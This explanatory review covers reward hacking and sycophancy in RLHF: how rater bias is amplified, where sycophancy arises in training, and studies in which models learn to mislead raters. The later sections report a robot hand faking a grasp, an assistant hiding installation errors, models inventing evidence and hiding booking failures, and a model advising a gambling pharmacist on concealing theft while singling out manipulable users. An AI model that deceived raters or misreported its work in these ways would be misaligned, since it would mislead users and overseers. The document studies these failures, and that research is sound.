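In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) change the reward model itself. An ordinary reward model adds up many internal features, each with a positive or negative weight. In theirs, features and weights cannot be negative, and training favours values close to zero. A feature such as length should then keep a substantial weight only if it helps predict choices across the whole dataset. The model also treats features and weights as uncertain, which should make it less sensitive to individual mislabelled comparisons.

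The researchers trained a reward model based on Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on 40,000 comparisons. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons was 74.2%, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary reward model and 69.9% for an ensemble. They also scored pairs of answers in which the worse one was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12. This suggests that the model relied less on length, though in experiments by Singhal and colleagues a lower correlation did not reliably lead to a better policy.

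Duan and colleagues then used an 8-billion-parameter version to train two open Llama models. They report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points across eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, but the individual scores they list give average gains of only 7.5 and 0.2. Most of the 7.5-point gain comes from one trivia benchmark, where the score rose from 33% to 72%.

GPT-4.1 preferred the first trained model in 50% of comparisons and the original in 22%, with the rest tied. Two human experts who judged 50 pairs preferred the trained model 51% of the time and the original 31%. These comparisons suggest that training improved the model, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the new reward model, because the original model had received no further training.

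### Errors that raters share

Several of these methods treat consistency as a sign that a score is reliable. The variance penalty has little effect on responses that the reward models score similarly. Ono and colleagues' method gives most weight to responses that would stay on the same side of the average if the reward model changed, and the sparse model favours features that predict choices throughout the data. A bias that most raters share can meet all of these conditions. The auditor has a similar weakness, because its examples of genuine answers come from the ones raters preferred. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss faults in the preference data.

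Suppose raters choose praise for the wedding speech over the frank answer in 90% of comparisons. Five reward models trained on enough of these choices would all score the praise about 2.2 higher, so a penalty for disagreement between the models (the variance penalty) would barely affect it. New comparisons from the same raters would show the same gap.

A KL penalty would reduce the effect of the bias, but only by reducing the effect of everything else the raters taught. Suppose the base policy writes praise half the time and the frank answer half the time. The ideal policy then writes praise 90% of the time when the penalty's strength, τ, is 1, and 61% of the time when τ is 5. The frank answer stays below its original 50% however large τ becomes.

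## How a mild preference for agreement becomes a sycophantic model

Sycophancy means endorsing or flattering the user when accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else. Agreeing with a correct claim or comforting someone who is grieving isn't sycophantic. The wedding-speech example assumed that raters choose praise over frankness nine times out of ten. In real preference data, raters favour agreement much less strongly and often choose answers that correct the user. Whether this mild preference makes a model sycophantic depends on how hard developers optimise and how often the model already agreed with users before RLHF.

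### Early evidence on model size and RLHF

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) reported the first large tests of sycophancy. In each question, an imaginary user describes himself and his views, then asks the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or research into language technology. A model that ignored the description would side with the user about half the time. Larger models sided with him more often, and the largest, with 52 billion parameters, did so on more than 90% of the philosophy and research questions. The model was already sycophantic before RLHF, and remained about as sycophantic however much RLHF it received.

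Tests on other companies' models gave different results about where the habit starts. According to *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*, a post on the Alignment Forum, OpenAI's pretrained model davinci sided with the user 56.7% of the time and its successor davinci-002 52.6%, both close to chance. Anthropic's starting model may not have been purely pretrained, which could explain the difference. In related work, Anthropic had first fine-tuned its models to imitate a polite and helpful assistant.

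In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested Google's PaLM models, with up to 540 billion parameters, on the same questions. Sycophancy rose with model size and with instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning that needs no human comparisons. The models even agreed with sums they could recognise as false if the user had first agreed with the sums.

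### What raters and reward models chose

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on ordinary requests rather than multiple-choice questions about opinions. The assistants gave warmer feedback on an argument or poem if the user said they liked it. When the user questioned an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

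To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a regression to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also tended to choose the more truthful answer.

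Another experiment tested whether the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored agreement above truth. For each of 266 common misconceptions, the researchers compared a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception with a truthful one. When the truthful answer only said the user was wrong, the persuasive answer scored higher 95% of the time. When the truthful answer also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but the persuasive answer still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The drop from 95% to 45% suggests that much of the first result occurred because a bare correction is a poor answer. The test was also deliberately hard, because each persuasive answer was the one that a similar reward model had scored highest out of 4,096.

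Crowdworkers without internet access compared the persuasive answers with the fuller corrections. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers had no stake in the user's belief, so their mistakes look like what Hosking and colleagues found, a failure to spot confidently stated errors, rather than a wish to please.

Optimising against the reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-n sampling with up to 32 responses made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or accept a false attribution, such as a claim that Sylvia Plath wrote a poem by John Donne. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, attribution errors and biased feedback both increased. Sharma and colleagues point out that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier training probably contributed, but a reward model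 that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it away.

They also made a less sycophantic version of the reward model by starting every conversation it scored with a request for truthful answers. The answers selected with this version were consistently less sycophantic than those selected with the original. So more truthful answers were available that the original did not select, even where optimising against it reduced sycophancy overall.

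### The condition for amplification

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation should increase agreement and when it should reduce it. They consider a prompt in which the user states or implies something false. Let A be 1 for a response that endorses the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. The ideal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/τ) and rescales, as explained earlier, and from this it follows that

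change in rate of agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/τ)) / Z.

The covariance and Z, the average of exp(r/τ), are both computed over the responses that the base policy would write to this prompt. If agreeing responses tend to have a higher exp(r/τ) than correcting ones, the covariance is positive and training makes the policy agree more often. If the covariance is negative, training makes the policy correct the user more often.

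Because A has only two values, the formula can be written as

change in rate of agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the base policy's rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/τ) among agreeing and correcting responses. The factor p(1 − p) measures the base policy's own uncertainty. It is largest when the policy agrees half the time and close to zero when it almost always corrects the user, or almost never does.

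Under weak optimisation pressure, exp(r/τ) is roughly 1 + r/τ, and the formula simplifies to

change in rate of agreement ≈ (1/τ) × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting).

So for a light touch of training, the direction depends only on which group has the higher average reward.

That difference in reward can be traced back to how raters choose in mixed pairs, where one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Only these pairs give information about how agreeing responses rank against correcting ones. If P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing response, its log-odds are log(P/(1 − P)). Shapira and colleagues average these log-odds over all mixed pairs and call the result the mixed-pair bias statistic. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry rule and the reward model has unlimited data, this statistic equals the difference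 in average reward, so agreement has the higher average reward exactly when the statistic is positive.

### How 60 to 40 becomes 96%

Suppose a user believes that humans use only a tenth of their brains, and raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 60% of the time, whichever two answers they see. Every agreeing answer then gets a higher reward than every correction, by the log-odds of that choice, log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the base policy agrees 30% of the time, the odds of agreement start at 0.3 to 0.7. Training multiplies those odds by 1.5 when the pressure 1/τ is 1, by 1.5⁵ (about 7.6) when it is 5, and by 1.5¹⁰ (about 58) when it is 10.

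The first row of the table gives the resulting rates of agreement. The other rows change one assumption each.

| Raters' choices | Agreement before training | 1/τ = 1 | 1/τ = 5 | 1/τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement wins 60 to 40 | 30% | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| Agreement wins 60 to 40 | 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |
| Nine in ten agreeing answers lose 40 to 60, and one in ten wins 73 to 27 | 30% | 27% | 86% | 99.9% |

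At a pressure of 1, the raters' mild preference has little effect. At 10, the policy endorses the myth 96% of the time, up from 30% in the base policy, even though raters chose the correction 40% of the time. This change moves the policy only about 1 nat from the base policy on this prompt, so a KL penalty loose enough to allow ordinary improvements could easily allow it too.

In the second row, the base policy's confidence slows the process. A policy that almost always corrects the myth still does so most of the time at a pressure of 10. Shapira and colleagues argue that such confidence effectively eliminates amplification. In the example, it protects well against weak pressure, but the odds of agreeing with the myth still grow by the same factor, so strong pressure can eventually overcome it.

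In the third row, the average agreeing answer gets a lower reward than the correction, so weak pressure reduces agreement. But one agreeing answer in ten, perhaps an unusually well-written one, gets a higher reward than any correction. As the pressure grows, these answers come to dominate the model's output. Conversely, raters may prefer agreement in most mixed pairs, yet a few excellent corrections that almost always win can give correction the higher average reward.

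Best-of-n sampling follows a similar rule with a different weight. The change in agreement is n times the covariance between A and U^(n − 1), where U is the fraction of the base policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. Only the ranking of the scores matters. In the first row's example, every agreeing answer outranks every correction, so the system returns a correction only if all n responses are corrections, which gives 76% agreement with four responses and 96% with nine. A preference of 51 to 49 would have the same effect if the reward model had learned it perfectly.

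### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested the optimisation half of their argument with questions from Sharma and colleagues' collection. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged a correct one. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. On most prompts the corrections scored higher on average, so optimisation should make a policy less sycophantic on those prompts.

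The researchers divided the prompts into those that favoured agreement and those that favoured correction, and applied best-of-n sampling to responses from a different model. As the theory predicts, agreement rose with n in the first group and fell in the second. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

This is good evidence that a reward model's average scores predict the direction of change even for another model's responses. It is weaker evidence about raters, because the researchers collected no human choices. A reward model may favour agreement because its raters did, or because it wrongly learned to reward a friendly opening. How the researchers generated the responses could also affect the gap, since a model prompted to defend a falsehood may write more or less fluently than one prompted to correct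 it.

The theory itself assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any set of scores and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues relax one assumption by allowing the reward model to mispredict raters' choices. The reward gap is then at least

mixed-pair bias − ε / (δ(1 − δ)),

where ε is the average error in the predicted probabilities on mixed pairs, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. In the 60-to-40 example with δ = 0.2, this guarantees a reward for agreement only if the average error is below about 6.5 percentage points. A larger error could cancel the raters' bias or add to it.

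The paper also derives a penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it, which belongs with the other remedies.

### How strongly raters favour agreement

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta measured the raters' side more directly in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used a language model to place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and to label whether the user's claim was valid. The model's judgments of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test items. The table covers three datasets. HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena from members of the public voting on answers from competing models, and Community Alignment from paid annotators in five countries.

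| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The 59% figures measure something different from the 60 to 40 split in the worked example, because they include cases where the user was right and choosing the more agreeable answer was good judgement. In both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, when users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer won about 14 percentage points more often than it lost, compared with about 11 and 9 points respectively across all claims.

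When the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Raters were therefore biased in favour of agreement in some datasets but not in others. Even where raters reward agreement for good reasons, a reward model that cannot distinguish valid claims from invalid ones may learn to reward agreement in general, which would be model error rather than rater bias.

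Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons raters might favour agreement with a false claim. A supportive answer may feel kinder, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief. A rater may also hold the same mistaken belief and pick the answer that confirms it. If the second reason matters much, bias should be worst where people rate answers to their own prompts, because independent raters would share the user's mistake only some of the time. The researchers offer this as a conjecture and do not test it. If it holds, it matters most for products that learn from their users' ratings. OpenAI added such ratings to the reward in its GPT-4o update of April 2025.

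Agreement's large lead in Chatbot Arena, where voters judge answers to their own questions, fits the conjecture. But agreement had a slightly larger lead overall in HH-RLHF, and the datasets also differ in topics, models and instructions. A proper test would have both the people who wrote the prompts and independent raters judge the same answers.

### Other sources of sycophancy

The amplification theory assumes a base policy that already agrees with some false claims, but it doesn't explain how that initial tendency arises. Text written by people contains plenty of polite agreement, and people online often talk with others who share their views. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment on OLMo 2, an open model, in which a suggested answer began to influence the model within the first few billion tokens of pretraining.

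In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) compared the versions of three small open models that developers had released from each stage of training. They used three tests. The first measured how often a model gave up a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user objected. The second reused the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues. In the third, the models gave personal advice, and the researchers counted responses that validated the user, avoided direct guidance or accepted a doubtful premise.

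| Test | Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
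| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Supervised fine-tuning had much larger effects on opinions and advice. The biggest later increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is supposed to reward only correctness. The pretrained models' scores are less reliable because these models often wrote malformed answers.

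The researchers also looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. They identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished agreeing with the user from disagreeing, and measured how strongly each training example produced it. On average, examples from supervised fine-tuning and preference training produced the pattern about equally strongly, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many examples during supervised fine-tuning. This evidence is only suggestive, because producing the pattern strongly does not show that training on an example made the model sycophantic.

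These results are evidence against the idea that sycophancy begins with RLHF, but we can learn little from them about human raters because AI systems supplied most of the preferences for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger models with prior preference training also wrote much of the material for supervised fine-tuning. Some of the raters' bias could have reached the small models through that material.

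In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) got a different result for OLMo 3 than Yang and colleagues did. They asked multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, then objected with one of 11 short challenges. OLMo 3 gave up the correct answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. Tülu 3 became slightly less sycophantic after DPO, as it had in Yang and colleagues' test. The two studies may disagree about OLMo 3 because Yang and colleagues used up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with citations. These rebuttals already swayed the fine-tuned model 60.5% of the time, which left less room for DPO to increase sycophancy.

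The increase in OLMo 3 did not come from data that favoured agreement. Blank and colleagues scored the preference pairs using Shapira and colleagues' definition of agreement, and found that chosen and rejected answers agreed with the user equally often. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time.

The cause seems to have been the models that wrote the answers. For half of the pairs, the developers took the chosen answer from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, because they assumed the larger model writes better answers. The larger model also gives in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. DPO trains a policy to become more like the source of the chosen answers and less like the source of the rejected ones, and the policy apparently picked up this difference along with the better writing. When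 the researchers trained on only these pairs, sycophancy reached 35%. When they swapped the chosen and rejected answers, it fell to 0.6%.

Across 15 such experiments, the ratio of the two source models' sycophancy rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not help, so the influence appears to be spread thinly through the data. A model can become sycophantic this way even if no rater likes agreement, and an audit of individual comparisons would miss the influence.

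Instructions to AI judges can also make a model sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring guidelines for 20 values chosen because they were likely to favour agreement. Some of the values sound harmless, but the guideline for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with each guideline, and again with one that rewarded the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the guidelines and 36.9% with their opposites. The gap was small, but it appeared for all 20 values and was still growing when training ended after 1,000 steps.

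The experiments make it hard to attribute a fixed share of sycophancy to preference training. Most of a model's tendency to agree often comes from earlier training. Preference training then strengthens or weakens that tendency depending on the reward for each kind of prompt, so large increases and decreases can average out to a modest change.

### How sycophantic current models are

In the most recent broad comparison, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a doubtful claim. They tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and measured how often each failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged. Failure rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some of the Claude models close to zero. All the models had gone through some form of preference training, so the wide range suggests that developers'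 choices matter a great deal.

The rate was also higher when the user's tone seemed closed to disagreement. Averaged over the models, it was 34.2% for these users and 14.0% for those who seemed open to disagreement, so users who seemed not to want a correction were less likely to get one.

Other tests give much higher figures. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which a simple statement of opinion led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. The small open models in the earlier table side with the user on more than 90% of opinion questions. These rates are not comparable, because each test applies different pressure and counts different responses as failures. None of them estimates how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use.

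Giving an assistant information about its user can make it more sycophantic without further training. Many products store a short profile of the user and show it to the model before each conversation. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The profiles and users were artificial, so the effect could be larger or smaller for real people, whose stored profiles may be incomplete or out of date.

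## How models learn to mislead the people who rate them

In an early experiment with human feedback, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. People compared short video clips of the hand, as they had for Christiano and colleagues' backflips. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

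Raters choose between answers based on what they believe about them. A policy can therefore earn a higher reward either by improving an answer or by making raters think it is better than it is, and training favours whichever raises the reward more. Misleading raters increases the rater bias, h − u. This can happen even if the raters don't change, because training moves the policy towards answers they misjudge. A policy can mislead raters by agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, hiding a failure or inventing evidence.

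*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classifies such failures by what the policy exploits. Padding an answer exploits a surface feature that tends to score well, concealing an error exploits a blind spot in the evaluator, and the robot hand exploited the camera through which people observed it. The white lines worked because the researchers had noticed the trick, and tricks are harder to notice when the output is a long program or an argument about an unfamiliar text.

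### Raters who see only part of what happened

An assistant may search the web or run commands that its user never sees. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF rewards in such cases. In their model, the rater sees only an observation, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. She chooses between two attempts using the Bradley-Terry rule, based on how good she expects each was. If the same events always produce the same observation and there are unlimited comparisons, the learned reward matches her estimate of each attempt's value instead of its true value, so training favours the policy whose results look best to her.

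A rater can overestimate or underestimate a policy's value. Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing a policy with the best one. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the rater than the best policy does and she overestimates its value by more on average. It shows overjustification if she underestimates its value by less on average than she does the best policy's, but its true value is lower. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who uses all of her weekly hour with her supervisor to describe last week's work. The supervisor learns more about what the student did, but they have no time left to plan what she should do next. Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best to the rater is not the best one, it shows at least one of these faults.

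One of their examples has an assistant install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package for running programs on a graphics card. Installing the driver is worth 1, and a successful CUDA installation adds 10. A failed one subtracts 5 if the error appears in the log, and a little more, say 6, if the assistant hides the failure by suppressing error messages.

After a hidden failure, only the driver appears in the log, just as if the assistant had never tried to install CUDA. Suppose the user thinks there is a 10% chance that such a log comes from a hidden failure. She then values the outcome at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, but values an openly reported failure at −4. Hiding the error raises her estimate by 4.4 and lowers the true value by 1, from −4 to −5.

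The table gives the average result of each policy if the installation succeeds half the time:

| Policy | True value | User's estimate at 10% suspicion | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip CUDA | 1.0 | 0.4 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| Try, and report errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try, and hide errors | 3.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Reporting errors is always the best policy, but training selects it only if the user's suspicion of a log that contains no errors is above 5/6 (about 83%). Very few people would be that suspicious. When Lang and colleagues ran a small simulation of this example, the learned behaviour switched at exactly the threshold the theory predicted.

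A very suspicious user creates the opposite problem, called overjustification. If the installation succeeds only 20% of the time, the assistant should skip it, because skipping is worth 1 and trying openly is worth −1. But at 90% suspicion, the user values the silent log at −4.4. Training therefore selects an open attempt that will probably fail, because she prefers a visible failure to a suspected hidden one.

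The problem would disappear if the user knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly about it. A developer could also try to account for her beliefs when learning the reward. Lang and colleagues did this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, and found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so even a developer who knew all the user's beliefs could not tell from her choices how much she minds the suppression.

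The theory assumes that people form a belief about every detail of a computer's state and that training data is unlimited, neither of which is true in practice. It shows what training rewards, but not how often a real assistant learns to do it.

### Persuading people who are short of time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes language models better at misleading real people. One model, based on Llama 2 7B, chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. Another model, based on DeepSeek-Coder 7B, wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their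 own tests on it.

The researchers trained the question-answering model with PPO against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes in Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest of the benchmark's tests. They counted a program as correct only if it passed all the tests, 34 on average.

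The table compares the models before and after RLHF. The last column shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer (their false-positive rate) on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
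| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed, so people approved more answers without getting more correct ones. With the first reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. Their effort did not drop, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540).

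Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the original sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model argued more consistently, quoted selectively from the passage and made subtler reasoning errors. In one case it convinced the evaluator of a wrong answer with made-up statistics.

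The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. It also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, so the evaluators had to rely on their own tests. On one problem, its program passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first one.

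As a check, the researchers also trained models to maximise true correctness. Accuracy improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the effect.

The time limits make the results harder to generalise. At 250 words a minute, reading the whole passage would take about 15 minutes, five times as long as the evaluators had. The limits were the same before and after training, so they cannot explain the increase by themselves, but people with more time might have caught the new errors. Wen and colleagues reply that public voters often spend only about a minute on a judgement. They did not test other time limits or more expert evaluators.

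The programming reward is also open to question. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing two tests because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), so it imitates a hurried reviewer reasonably well. But a developer who had all 34 tests would have little reason to base the reward on only two.

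Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raised a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, and may explain much of the result. When they fixed the problems in one of the three settings, they found no evidence for the original claims. Wen considers the setup realistic, according to a reader's comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique.

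The figures in the table are no longer reliable estimates of what ordinary RLHF does, although one failed replication does not show whether the results hold in the other two settings. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Such training could exploit a well-documented weakness in human raters. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. It remains unclear how often standard training makes models more misleading by exploiting this weakness.

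There is little evidence from newer models. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studied a different behaviour: seeming to comply with a harmful request while giving an answer that would not work. It compared six versions of open models, some trained only with supervised fine-tuning and others also with DPO. The DPO versions gave such answers slightly less often, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.44). Six versions are too few to detect a modest effect in either direction, and the test did not measure whether people accepted wrong answers to ordinary questions.

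### Simulated users who reward bad behaviour

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies training on ratings from users instead of paid raters. Other language models played the users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their scenarios. In each round, the model talked with the simulated users, who rated its replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model on these labels with KTO, a method similar to DPO that doesn't need paired comparisons.

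| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about personal problems | Support for a harmful wish, such as to gamble or steal | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip or event | No mention that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, discourage the booking or keep asking for details |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user taking the risk and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
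| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to manage the stock so that nobody would notice.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward such replies, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would. But they did not tell the model what tactics to use, and its safety training discouraged many of the tactics it learned. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

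The researchers then changed the personal-problems setting so that only some users would give good ratings to harmful encouragement. A short profile described these manipulable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were manipulable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice.

The formula for the ideal policy helps explain why such a small share is enough. It applies to each prompt separately, so being rare does not protect manipulable users if the prompt reveals who they are. Suppose encouragement scores 1 higher than sound advice with these users and 1 lower with everyone else, and the base policy encourages harmful wishes 1% of the time. At τ = 0.1, the ideal policy would encourage the manipulable users more than 99% of the time and the others almost never. If the model could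 not tell them apart, encouragement would score 0.96 lower on average, and the ideal policy would almost always give everyone sound advice.

The model could target manipulable users without being told they were gullible. In further tests, half of the users were manipulable. When all users opened with the same messages, the model had to identify the manipulable ones during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and 20% of conversations with the others. In another test, the profiles distinguished the two groups only by favourite colour, red or blue. The model learned to target the manipulable users faster than when the profile called them gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" had initially made it more careful.

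Williams and colleagues tried two defences. The first, mixing ordinary safety data into the training, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the personal-problems setting, even when such data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could give a developer false confidence. Even without safety data, these tests often failed to detect the harmful training. When only 2% of users were manipulable, the trained model's scores were the same as the original's.

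They also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming false successes and began discouraging users from booking, for example by asking whether they wanted to travel in such weather. The filter often missed this, even though its input showed that the booking had failed and its instructions were to treat hiding errors as deception. For personal problems and politics, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

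The researchers acknowledge that their simulations are unrealistic in some ways. For example, the booking tool always fails, and the risky choices always turn out well. They argue that the results matter as long as some real users would give such ratings, and say that collecting new ratings from people during training would be costly and ethically difficult. For evidence from people, they cited Wen and colleagues' study, whose reliability is now in doubt. Micah Carroll, who co-led the work on simulated users, also co-wrote the critique.

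Users may be easier to exploit than paid raters, because a user's messages or stored profile can reveal weaknesses specific to that person. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. A paid rater who holds the conversation herself is less protected, because her messages can also reveal her weaknesses.

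### Whether misleading people counts as deception

In these experiments, "deception" means behaviour that wins approval by creating false beliefs. Lang and colleagues use the definition from a 2024 survey by Peter Park and others, which is systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of a goal other than truth. This definition does not require the system to understand what it is doing, but other researchers, such as Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, also require intent. When Wen and colleagues call the behaviour in their study "unintended", they mean only that the developers did not want it.

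If deception requires intent, the robot hand probably didn't deceive anyone, because nothing in the experiment suggests that it represented the camera or what people would believe. Training favoured the movements that people chose. The favourite-colour test shows that a model can also single out manipulable users without any sign that it understands why they are vulnerable.

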